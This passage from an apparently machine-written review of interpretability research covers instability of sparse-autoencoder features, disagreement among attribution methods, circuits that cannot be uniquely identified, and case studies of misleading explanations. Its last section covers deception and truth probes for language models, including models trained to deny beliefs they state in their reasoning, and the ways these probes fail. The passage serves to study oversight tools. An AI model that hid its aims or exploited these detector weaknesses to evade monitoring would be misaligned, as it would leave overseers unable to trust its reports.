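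The easiest way to repeat a training run is to change only the random seed, which sets an SAE's starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs this way, on the same activations in the same order. Because latents have no fixed order, Paulo and Belrose matched them one to one across each pair to maximize total similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

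Two SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, each with 32,768 latents, shared only 42% of them. Two trained on Llama 3 8B, each with 131,000 latents, shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight.

Latents without a match had lower auto-interpretability scores on average, but many looked good. One was labeled "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations" and had a detection score of 0.87. Its closest partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and fired on short strings of characters inside longer words. Someone who had trained only one SAE would have had no reason to doubt the court citations latent.

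Even agreement between SAEs can come from a shared seed. An earlier study matched latents between neighbouring layers in Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs. Paulo and Belrose learned from the developers that every SAE in the collection started from the same seed, so the shared starting weights probably contributed to the matches.

### Similar scores without the same features

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. With 5 million activations, reconstruction and probing with one latent were already close to the reference. Auto-interpretability was sometimes higher with less data.

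The features were much less similar. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-2B. "Same partner" means that the encoder and decoder directions both pointed to the same latent in the reference SAE, and "shared" also requires both similarities to exceed 0.7.

| Training activations | BatchTopK: same partner | BatchTopK: shared | ReLU: same partner | ReLU: shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
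| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

Having the same partner is weak evidence of agreement by itself, because a latent and its partner can fire on unrelated text. One latent from a 5-million SAE fired on medical words, particularly about cancer, while its partner in the reference fired on mathematical expressions and code.

These figures have no ceiling to compare them with. Two SAEs that each saw 500 million activations might also share well under half of their latents, which would make 28.9% less of a shortfall than it seems. The figures may also be too high. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched latents have the same index number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely unless both SAEs had started from the same weights. If they did, SAEs with different seeds would probably share even fewer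 latents.

Two SAEs can get similar benchmark scores while most of their latents differ. We would expect this if the scores are too coarse to show which features an SAE has found, as Korznikov and colleagues' results with frozen dictionaries suggested.

### Failure, or several valid decompositions

One reading of these results is that SAE training often fails. The loss has many local optima, so runs with different seeds may reach different ones, and any single SAE misses features that others find.

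The other reading is that activations allow several equally good decompositions. Suppose a model represents hue as a circle. One SAE could cover the circle with latents for red, green and blue, and another could use yellow, cyan and magenta. Each latent would be 60 degrees from its nearest neighbour in the other SAE, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none would count as shared even though both SAEs describe the same circle.

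Paulo and Belrose suggest treating an SAE as a useful way to divide up activations, not as a list of the features a model uses. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more direct support for reading an SAE as a list of the model's features. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 that differed only in their random seed and measured how often each latent reappeared. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning they had a match in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, with a match in at most 5%.

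The unstable latents fired less than half as often as the stable ones, and their labels mentioned substrings in 39% of cases, compared with 11%. Removing them barely affected the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many to allow for their rarity. Their individual directions changed with the seed, but together they covered much the same part of the activation space in every run.

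A synthetic test shows how this could happen. Of 100 known features, 80 pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs found the 80 almost every time, but latents for the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, because many sets of directions can describe the same plane.

The existence of several valid decompositions can cause instability, but it is less clear that it causes most of the instability in GPT-2. The unstable latents cover a large region, with an effective dimension of around 60% of the maximum, which could contain wrong directions as well as valid alternatives. More training doesn't resolve this either, since the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

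Under both readings, a claim that "the model has a feature for X" is unreliable if X appears in only one run. Stability across runs can also help distinguish a trained network from a random one, which is often impossible with label scores. In a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply.

But stable latents can still be wrong. In one comparison, 81% of latents in a classic ReLU SAE were stable, against 52% in a TopK SAE with about as many active latents. Yet the ReLU SAE reconstructed the activations less well (explained variance of 0.83 against 0.89) and used the sparsity penalty that encourages absorption. A deterministic method, such as integrated gradients with a fixed baseline, gives the same result every time, whether or not it is right.

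Runs can also seem to disagree more than they do. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) studied TopK SAEs, which keep only the 16 or 32 highest-scoring latents for each token. A latent just below the cutoff counts as inactive, so a tiny change in its score can switch it on. On five public pairs of SAEs, switching off a single latent changed which latents the next layer's SAE kept in 74–89% of cases. When Li transferred an attribution graph from one seed to another, much of it disappeared, and the missing part was on latents just below the cutoff. Two seeds may therefore produce different graphs from almost the same scores.

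### When attribution methods disagree

Two different methods are more likely to make different errors than two runs of the same method. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods conflict.

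The researchers turned the interviewees' descriptions of a conflict into six measures. Suppose a review calls a film "superb" and "never dull", and two methods list its four most important words in order, with the sign of each word's share:

- Method A: superb (+), dull (−), plot (+), ending (+)
- Method B: superb (+), dull (+), ending (+), slow (−)

| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
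| Feature agreement | Words on both lists | 3/4 |
| Rank agreement | Words on both lists at the same rank | 2/4 |
| Sign agreement | Words on both lists with the same sign | 2/4 |
| Signed rank agreement | Words on both lists with the same rank and sign | 1/4 |
| Rank correlation | The order of words the user chooses, here "superb", "dull" and "ending" | 1 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of those words in the same order | 3/3 |

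The same two lists score anywhere from 0.25 to 1 depending on the measure, so a claim that two methods agree means little unless it states the measure and the score expected by chance. One of the datasets describes criminal defendants by seven features, and the researchers compared the top five. Two random rankings of seven features share on average 5/7, or 71%, of their top five, so a feature agreement of 0.7 on that dataset would not show that two methods agree more than chance.

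Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on tables, text and images. On news articles, most pairs of methods matched in both word and rank for fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. On photographs, agreement depended on the methods and on the size of the regions. LIME and KernelSHAP, which both fit a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input, had a rank correlation of 0.90 over large regions. The rank correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, was 0.001 over single pixels.

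In another study, 25 participants saw pairs of conflicting explanations and chose which to rely on. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that the explanation matched their intuition. Nearly a quarter were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Fourteen participants had encountered such conflicts in their own work. Of these, seven used personal rules, such as picking a favourite method, five had no way to decide, and only two proposed measuring how well each explanation matched the model.

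Using intuition to choose between maps that disagree is particularly risky, because the map that seems right may be faithful to the data rather than to the model.

### Agreement as a test of correctness

Some researchers used agreement between methods as a measure of quality. One influential 2019 paper argued that attention weights don't explain a model's output, partly because they correlated poorly with other attribution methods. Later papers presented higher correlations as an improvement. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) tested whether the established methods agreed with each other well enough to serve as a standard.

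One study compared five methods on five text datasets using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ was 0.43 for a BiLSTM, an older kind of network, and 0.11 for DistilBERT, a small transformer. A τ of 0.11 means that two methods order about 55% of word pairs the same way, compared with 50% by chance.

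Neely and colleagues reject the premise that agreement measures correctness, which would imply that at most one of the five methods could be nearly right about DistilBERT. No method is established as a standard for judging the others. A ranking of words also describes only a small part of what a model does, so several different rankings may be equally faithful. For example, if two words together reveal a contradiction between two sentences, it isn't clear which word should rank higher.

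Agreement can also depend heavily on the model. On the same set of film-review sentences, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT had a τ of 0.87 for the BiLSTM and 0.05 for DistilBERT. High agreement on one network is therefore weak evidence about how the methods will do on another. The researchers excluded pairs with similar algorithms, such as integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP, from their averages because such methods agree partly by construction.

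Low correlations can mislead too. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) points out that similar explanations don't always produce correlated rankings. Suppose two maps of a ten-word review both give nearly all the credit to "superb" and tiny shares to the other nine words, but in opposite orders. Their τ is (9 − 36)/45 = −0.6, although a reader would learn the same thing from both.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) gives developers a way to control, during training, how much explanation methods disagree about a model. Training for agreement might produce a model that is easier to explain, but the agreement is then no longer independent evidence that the explanations are right.

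### Combining probes, autoencoders and attribution

Methods of different kinds should share fewer errors. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) applied three kinds to the question of how GPT-2 Small handles sentiment. They trained probes on SAE latents and used three attribution methods (SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input) to find which latents mattered to each probe. Then they altered the latents and measured the change in GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful".

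The three attribution methods agreed perfectly on a linear probe, but only because their formulas become identical in that case. Each multiplies a latent's weight in the probe by the difference between the latent's activation and a baseline, so their agreement doesn't count as three separate confirmations.

With a nonlinear probe, the formulas differ, and the three methods' rankings correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80. They correlated with the size of the measured effects at only 0.20 to 0.28, and no method reliably predicted the direction of the effect. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between attribution methods isn't evidence that they have found what matters causally. The experiment supports this, but the attribution methods were explaining the probe, while the interventions tested GPT-2. All three methods may have correctly explained a probe that used information GPT-2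 didn't use.

Agreement was more informative in *Decodability is Not Causality*, which compared two rankings of SAE latents in Gemma-2-9B. One ranked latents by how closely they lined up with a truth probe, and the other by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to them. Only 12 latents were in the top 100 of both, but fewer than one would be expected by chance. Removing latents that ranked high on both lists changed 13–27% of the model's answers, depending on how many the researchers removed. Removing latents that ranked high only on the probe list changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

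Here the two rankings were based on different evidence, the probe's labels and the model's output. But the comparison leaves out latents that ranked high only in the ranking based on the model's output. Those latents might have changed just as many answers, in which case agreement with the probe added nothing.

A conflict between methods can also be a useful warning. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes a probe that predicts whether a prompt given to Gemma-3-1B is a test or real use. No SAE latent had a cosine similarity above 0.20 with the probe's direction, and most of the latents that differed strongly between the two kinds of prompt responded to formatting. This mismatch, which the probe's accuracy alone would not have revealed, may mean that the model spreads the concept over many latents or that the probe also responds to formatting.

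### Several explanations that fit equally well

The calculation at the start assumed that a claim is either true or false and that methods differ only in how often they are right. Non-identifiability is a deeper problem, because several incompatible explanations can pass every test a researcher applies. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its definition of identifiability from statistics, where a model is identifiable if different parameters always predict different observations, so that enough data would single out the right ones. If explanations aren't identifiable, choices such as the dataset or the optimiser can determine which one a method returns.

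*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) showed how severe this can be by studying networks small enough to search exhaustively. Its main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this in several ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Or it could check whether only the first is 1, check whether only the second is 1, and combine the answers.

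The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers searched for explanations in two ways:

- **Find a circuit, then interpret it.** They ran every possible subnetwork by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. Then they looked for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate that fitted its activations. Each circuit had about 536 such readings on average, for a total of 45,543.
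- **Choose an algorithm, then locate it.** They took two ways of computing XOR and searched for neurons that could stand for the intermediate steps. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, and both algorithms were among them.

Most of these explanations are incompatible, even though the 159 mappings had all passed an intervention test.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm search. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

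These are toy networks, and XOR has only four possible inputs, so many explanations can fit. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to about four. Language models use their neurons for far more tasks, so they might allow fewer explanations of each behaviour. Stricter criteria would also help, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. Nobody has shown that either would leave only one explanation for a language model.

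If an explanation only has to predict what the network will do on familiar inputs, any of the 85 circuits is good enough. The choice of explanation matters more to someone who wants to edit the network. Of the two algorithms, only the one that checks whether both inputs are on has a step that they could disable to turn XOR into OR.

Two teams that use the same search procedure may both find the same one of the 85 circuits because the procedure favours it, so their agreement doesn't prove that the circuit is the right explanation. If they find different circuits, at least one explanation is wrong or the evidence can't decide between them, and neither team should present its circuit as the way the network works. A second team would be more useful if it looked for an intervention for which the competing explanations predict different outputs.

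## Cases in which a convincing explanation misled its users

In each of these five cases, people had a clean result and no obvious reason to doubt it. One of the checks described so far could have warned them, though in some cases only if they had used the right version of it.

### BERT neurons that changed their meaning

A popular way to find out what a neuron represents is to collect the inputs that activate it most and look for what they have in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tried this on BERT's last layer. Neuron 221 seemed easy to interpret because, of 164,246 questions from Quora, those that activated it most were about the meaning of particular songs.

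The researchers then gave BERT other texts. In a set of Wikipedia sentences, neuron 221 responded most to sentences that began with a date and reported an event. In novels, it responded to descriptions of people taking things out of briefcases and pockets. Anyone using only one of these datasets would have found a clear interpretation and no evidence of the others.

To measure how common such patterns were, annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen each set.

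| How the researchers chose the ten sentences | Both annotators saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest activation of a neuron (25 sets) | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Furthest along a random direction (33 sets) | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| At random (29 sets) | 14% | 38% | 48% |

The neurons seemed meaningful when compared with randomly chosen sentences, but random directions produced patterns just as often, and there is no reason to expect a random direction to represent a single concept. Although both comparisons are null tests, the one with random sentences rules out only the possibility that annotators see patterns in anything. A researcher who ran only that test would have been reassured without good reason.

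Patterns appear along almost any direction because BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest out in a given direction are often neighbours. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the activation space, so the same direction leads to a different cluster in each. On average, a neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets. Testing on a second dataset would therefore also have exposed the problem.

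Some directions in BERT have a more stable meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted each dataset's sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and counted common words in each group. For about 1.6% of neuron-word pairs, the word became steadily more common, or steadily rarer, from group to group in all four datasets. If the order were random, this would happen for about one pair in 100 million. But reading the top ten sentences is a poor way to find such directions, because those sentences may also have something else in common.

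### Labels that fit only the strongest examples

In 2023, OpenAI researchers used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. They scored each label by having GPT-4 predict the neuron's activations from it and correlating the predictions with the real activations. This was an early form of the auto-interpretability score. They took a score above 0.8 to mean that a label accounted for most of what strongly activated the neuron. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 labels that scored at least 0.8.

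One evaluation tested 300 neuron labels that had all received high scores. The researchers wrote sentences about things each label covered and searched a large collection of text for anything else that activated the neuron. The neurons fired on only 64% of the test phrases that their labels covered, and the labels covered only 50% of the phrases on which the neurons fired. For example, a neuron labeled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but did not fire on one instance of "Thursday", and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. The original scores barely correlated with these results (−0.1), although that is less surprising given that all the scores were high.

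The original score missed these errors because it used only ten passages per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five random ones. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one passage in 1,000 mentions 2001, the chance that any of the five random passages does is about 0.5%. The label would nearly always get a perfect score, even though it is wrong about 2001.

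A null test that shuffled the labels among neurons would not have caught the errors in these labels. When Huang and colleagues paired labels with random neurons, the F1 was 0, compared with 0.56 for the real pairs, so the labels did contain some information. Finding the errors required deliberately chosen counterexamples, such as a female doctor to test whether a neuron represents "doctor" or "male".

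The labels did even worse in an intervention test. The researchers used prompts such as "The year after 2023 is", replaced some neurons' activations with those from a prompt about another year, and checked whether the answer changed to match. On most tasks, choosing neurons by their GPT-4 labels worked no better than choosing them at random. Choosing neurons whose activations tracked the concept worked much better, but still required hundreds of neurons. The labels are therefore a poor guide for editing the model, though part of the problem is that single neurons have little effect on their own.

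### Attribution maps in the hands of users

People often recommend attribution maps for spotting faulty models. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people, most of whom had some experience with machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw pictures of dogs, each with a model's predicted breed and an attribution map, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

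One model was sound. Three others gave obviously wrong answers because the researchers had randomised the last layer of one, trained another on random labels and shown the third breeds it had never seen. Participants rejected all three, but they mostly cited the predicted breeds as their reason and rarely cited the maps.

The remaining model was harder to judge. The researchers had trained it on pictures in which each breed had its own background, such as snow for the Great Pyrenees. The test pictures had the same backgrounds, so the model could name the right breed without looking at the dog. These are the average ratings:

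| Attribution method | Sound model | Model that relied on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

With integrated gradients, the faulty model did slightly better than the sound one. With the other two methods, its ratings were much lower. Some participants still recommended it, even though most said its maps did not highlight what they expected. It is also hard to say how much the maps helped, because participants could see the odd backgrounds for themselves.

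In a larger study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. They told one group that the models might rely on spurious cues and did not tell the other. Besides SmoothGrad, they tested TCAV, which measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user defines with example images, and influence functions, which list the training images that most affected a prediction. A control group saw only predictions. The table shows the median ratings.

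| What participants saw | Not told: sound model | Not told: faulty model | Told: sound model | Told: faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The median participant rejected the faulty model only after being told about spurious cues and seeing TCAV. The researchers conclude that none of the explanations was effective when users didn't know what to look for. That is fair if "effective" means getting people to reject the model, but SmoothGrad and TCAV did lower the uninformed group's median from 4 to 3, so they raised some doubt.

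The maps were also unreliable. In a test without participants, the researchers trained models on X-rays of hands and put a hospital's tag on the images from one age group. On tagged images, maps from models that relied on the tag had a structural similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to an ideal map that marked only the tag. Maps from sound models, which ignored the tag, still scored 0.46 to 0.61, so a map that highlights the tag is only weak evidence that the model uses it. When the cue was a blurred background instead, maps from the models that relied on it scored only 0.13 to 0.21, so a map that highlights nothing suspicious isn't good evidence that the model is sound.

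Randomising the model's weights wouldn't have revealed the false alarms, since the plain gradient passes that test and still produced them. Testing the maps on a model known to ignore the tag did reveal them, which is the same reason auditing games need harmless models. For a user with a single model, the simplest check is to paste the tag onto images that lack it and count how often the prediction changes. The researchers used this check to confirm which of their own models were faulty, but it works only for cues that somebody has thought of.

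*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare how well different kinds of explanation reveal unknown cues, and argues, more optimistically, that some may be effective. Even if they are, users still have to notice the information and act on it, which many participants in the dog study did not do.

### Concepts that seemed unique to a chat model

Developers turn a base model, which only continues text, into a chat assistant through further training. Researchers would like to know which concepts this training adds. In 2024, Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder, which is a sparse dictionary trained on two models at once. Each latent j has a single activation fⱼ for both models but a separate direction in each:

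base reconstruction = f₁d₁ᵇᵃˢᵉ + f₂d₂ᵇᵃˢᵉ + … + constant

chat reconstruction = f₁d₁ᶜʰᵃᵗ + f₂d₂ᶜʰᵃᵗ + … + constant

If only the chat model uses a concept, the latent's base direction should shrink to length zero. The researchers therefore compared the two lengths:

Δ = ½ × (1 + (‖dᶜʰᵃᵗ‖ − ‖dᵇᵃˢᵉ‖) / max(‖dᶜʰᵃᵗ‖, ‖dᵇᵃˢᵉ‖))

Δ is 1 for a latent with no base direction, 0.5 for one whose base and chat directions have equal lengths, and 0 for one with no chat direction. The latents formed three distinct groups around these values, and the group near 1 looked like a list of what chat training had added. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, repeated the experiment on Gemma-2-2B and its chat version and found 3,176 of these "chat-only" latents, most of which were not specific to the chat model.

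The fault lay in the sparsity penalty, which for each latent is

λ × fⱼ × (‖dⱼᵇᵃˢᵉ‖ + ‖dⱼᶜʰᵃᵗ‖)

The sparsity penalty creates false chat-only latents in two ways. One is complete shrinkage, which can happen when a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base model. Suppose the concept's strength is 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, and the penalty weight λ is 0.8. Including the concept in the base reconstruction would reduce the squared error by 0.3² = 0.09 but increase the penalty by 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. Training therefore sets the base direction to zero, and Δ, which measures how specific the latent is to the chat model, is 1 instead of 0.85.

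In latent decoupling, the crosscoder does reconstruct the concept in the base model, but with other latents. Suppose the concept has strength 1 in both models. One shared latent incurs a penalty of λ × (1 + 1) = 2λ. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent for the same concept together incur λ + λ = 2λ. The penalty therefore doesn't favor the shared latent, and Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only latents that pointed in exactly the same direction.

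They exposed both problems with a method they call latent scaling. It takes what the latent contributes to the chat model, fⱼdⱼᶜʰᵃᵗ, and finds the multiple β of it that best fits each model's real activations h. The ratio of the two multiples simplifies to

ν = βᵇᵃˢᵉ / βᶜʰᵃᵗ = Σ fⱼ(dⱼᶜʰᵃᵗ · hᵇᵃˢᵉ) / Σ fⱼ(dⱼᶜʰᵃᵗ · hᶜʰᵃᵗ)

where the sums run over many inputs. It is near 0 if the concept is specific to the chat model and near 1 if it is equally present in both. In the example of shrinkage, it would be 0.3. To tell the two problems apart, the researchers also computed ratios for the reconstruction and for the error it leaves. A shrunken concept ends up in the base model's error, and a decoupled one in its reconstruction. On the reconstruction, many chat-only latents had ratios as high as those of latents that both models clearly shared.

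When a BatchTopK limit on the number of active latents replaced the penalty, most of the latents that Δ marked as chat-only passed both tests. The limit doesn't directly penalize the length of a direction, so it removes the cause of shrinkage. It also discourages decoupling, because two latents for one concept take up two of the limited active slots when one would be enough.

An intervention supported the correction. The researchers added the contributions of selected latents to the base model's activation, ran the rest of the chat model on the result, and measured how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's own. Among the top BatchTopK latents, the half with the higher Δ closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens measured, and the other half closed 6%. In the original crosscoder, the half with the higher Δ did no better than the other half. But when the same latents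 were ranked by latent scaling, the best half nearly matched BatchTopK. The original crosscoder had therefore also found many of the real differences, but ranking by Δ didn't separate them from the false ones.

Several of the surviving latents make sense for a chat model. One fires when the user states something false, and another responds much more strongly to "When were you scared?" than to "When are people scared?". Several relate to refusal, including one that fires on a remark about disliking French people but not on a question about building a bomb. About 40% fire mostly on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's.

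The list is still incomplete, because over full responses, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the chat model's behaviour as the part it captured. The method also can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that chat training has taught the model to use in new situations.

Checking what the reconstruction left out would have caught the shrinkage earlier, and synthetic data with known shared concepts could have caught both problems. A null test, in which a crosscoder is trained on two copies of the same model, might have caught the decoupling, because every "chat-only" latent would be false. It would not have caught this kind of shrinkage, which requires a concept that is weaker in one model than in the other.

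### Sparse autoencoders against ordinary probes

The last case concerns the claim that SAE latents are useful for classification. If latents correspond to concepts, a classifier built on them should need fewer examples and be less easily misled by noise. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported that probes on SAE latents did slightly better than ordinary probes on raw activations. But they used only one dataset, and their ordinary probe was weak because of how they combined a text's tokens. For both probes, they took the highest value that each latent or activation entry reached anywhere in the text, although single activation entries usually have no meaning of their own.

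Kantamneni and colleagues ran a stricter comparison on their 113 datasets. For each dataset, they selected whichever of five ordinary methods, from logistic regression to small neural networks, did best on validation data. They then added SAE probes to the options and measured whether results on new data improved. With plenty of clean data, they selected an SAE probe for 14 datasets, and average performance fell slightly.

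SAEs didn't help in four harder settings either:

| Setting | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Little data | From 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful average gain from adding SAE probes |
| Unbalanced classes | From 5% to 95% positive examples | No meaningful average gain from adding SAE probes |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | SAE probes did worse than logistic regression on average |
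| Unfamiliar inputs | Eight datasets with changes such as translation | SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression |

The researchers also traced how the earlier result could have come about. SAE probes that read only the last token beat the ordinary methods in 2.2% of comparisons. Taking each latent's highest value over the whole text raised this to 19.6%, but the ordinary methods were still reading only the last token. When the researchers added an ordinary probe that learns which tokens to attend to, the SAEs' share of wins fell to 8.7%.

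In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* (2025), Kantamneni and Engels, who had hoped SAEs would outperform other methods, describe being repeatedly misled by promising results that disappeared once they found a strong baseline. Comparison with a strong baseline works much like a null test, because an SAE probe's performance is evidence for the SAE only to the extent that it exceeds that of the best method without one.

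Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar result when Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike the training data. SAEs did worse than simple linear probes, which also needed little compute, and the team decided to give basic research on SAEs a lower priority. The two results are not fully independent, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both projects.

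Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's later, broader shift from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working on problems that matter directly for the safety of advanced AI, with progress measured on concrete tasks. It recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting or probing, and designing new ones only when those fail. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, gives an example from Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet recognises when it is being tested, where simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

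The best defense of SAEs is that these tasks did not suit them. Their main advantage is finding concepts that nobody listed in advance, but every comparison above started with labels, the setting where probes are strongest. Kantamneni and colleagues partly agree, saying that SAEs may be useful for other tasks and that even a dictionary of the model's true features might help a probe only a little.

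Researchers found a single latent in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences, including many that a standard dataset had marked as grammatical. The majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the dataset's labels. On the sentences with wrong labels, the latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression. But the logistic regression results had also pointed to many of the bad labels, so the researchers could have discovered the problem without an SAE.

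As the reply argues, SAEs can lose to probes and still be useful for discovery, but that argument doesn't show that they are good at it. To show that, investigators without labels would have to compare SAEs with the best other methods of looking for something unknown. AuditBench comes close to this comparison, and prompting tools did best there.

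## Truth and deception probes that tracked something else

A model that hides its aims may give the same answers as an honest one, so researchers want probes that detect lying from the model's activations. Such probes take little compute and often score almost perfectly on data like their training data. But tests on other data have shown that many of them learned to detect something that merely correlated with lying in their training examples.

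### Where the labels come from

A common method, which Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues developed in 2025, trains the probe on pairs of instructions. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researcher puts the same factual statement after two different system prompts (instructions that precede a conversation), one telling the model to pretend to be honest and the other telling it to pretend to be deceptive. A logistic regression then learns to tell from the activations which instruction the model received. Training leaves out the last five tokens so that the probe can't just detect whether the statement turns out to be true. To use the probe, the researcher averages its scores over a reply and flags the reply if the average exceeds a threshold, usually one that flags 1% of ordinary answers.

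A probe's threshold can also cause silent failure. The original probe reportedly caught at least 96% of lies at a false-positive rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and after they corrected it, the share of lies caught fell to 73.2%. AUROC would not have revealed the mistake because it doesn't depend on a threshold.

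A deeper problem is that the labels record an instruction, not a lie. Researchers usually define a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false, but they can't observe what a model believes. They have to infer it, typically from what the model says when it has no reason to lie. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give three reasons to doubt the resulting labels:

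- A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may have learned a reflex, with no aim of misleading Alice.
- A model told to play a deceptive character may only be following instructions within a fiction.
- A prompt may change what the model believes, in which case it can contradict its earlier answer and still be honest.

Training a model to lie doesn't solve this, because a model trained to say that the sky is green might come to believe it. Cooney and colleagues looked at seven families of such models and found limited evidence that they held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. They also point out that the problem is circular, because a researcher must already have some way of detecting the lie to prove that a model believes the opposite of what it says.

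As a partial solution, they trained 13 models that state a hidden belief in their written reasoning and deny it in their answers. One writes in its reasoning that the user is female and uses feminine endings when it translates into French, but tells the user that it doesn't know their gender. On lies that a prompt had asked for, three detectors based on activations or token probabilities had a median balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed) of 0.81 to 0.85. This fell to between 0.50 and 0.65 on the trained liars. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected models whose beliefs were visible there.

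### A truth probe without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid labels altogether. They turned each yes-or-no question into two texts, one answering "Yes" and the other "No". They subtracted the average activation of each group, so that the final word alone wouldn't separate the texts, and trained a probe to minimise

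(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities the probe gives to the "Yes" text and the "No" text being true. The left-hand term requires the two to add up to 1. The other term stops the probe from giving 0.5 to both. Burns and colleagues argued that few features of a language model other than truth would behave this way.

The probe's average accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%.

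However, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question mentions a banana, can satisfy the training objective perfectly. Let h be 1 for questions that have the property and 0 for the rest, and set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The left-hand term is then (h − h)² = 0. The other term is also 0, because one of the two probabilities is always 0.

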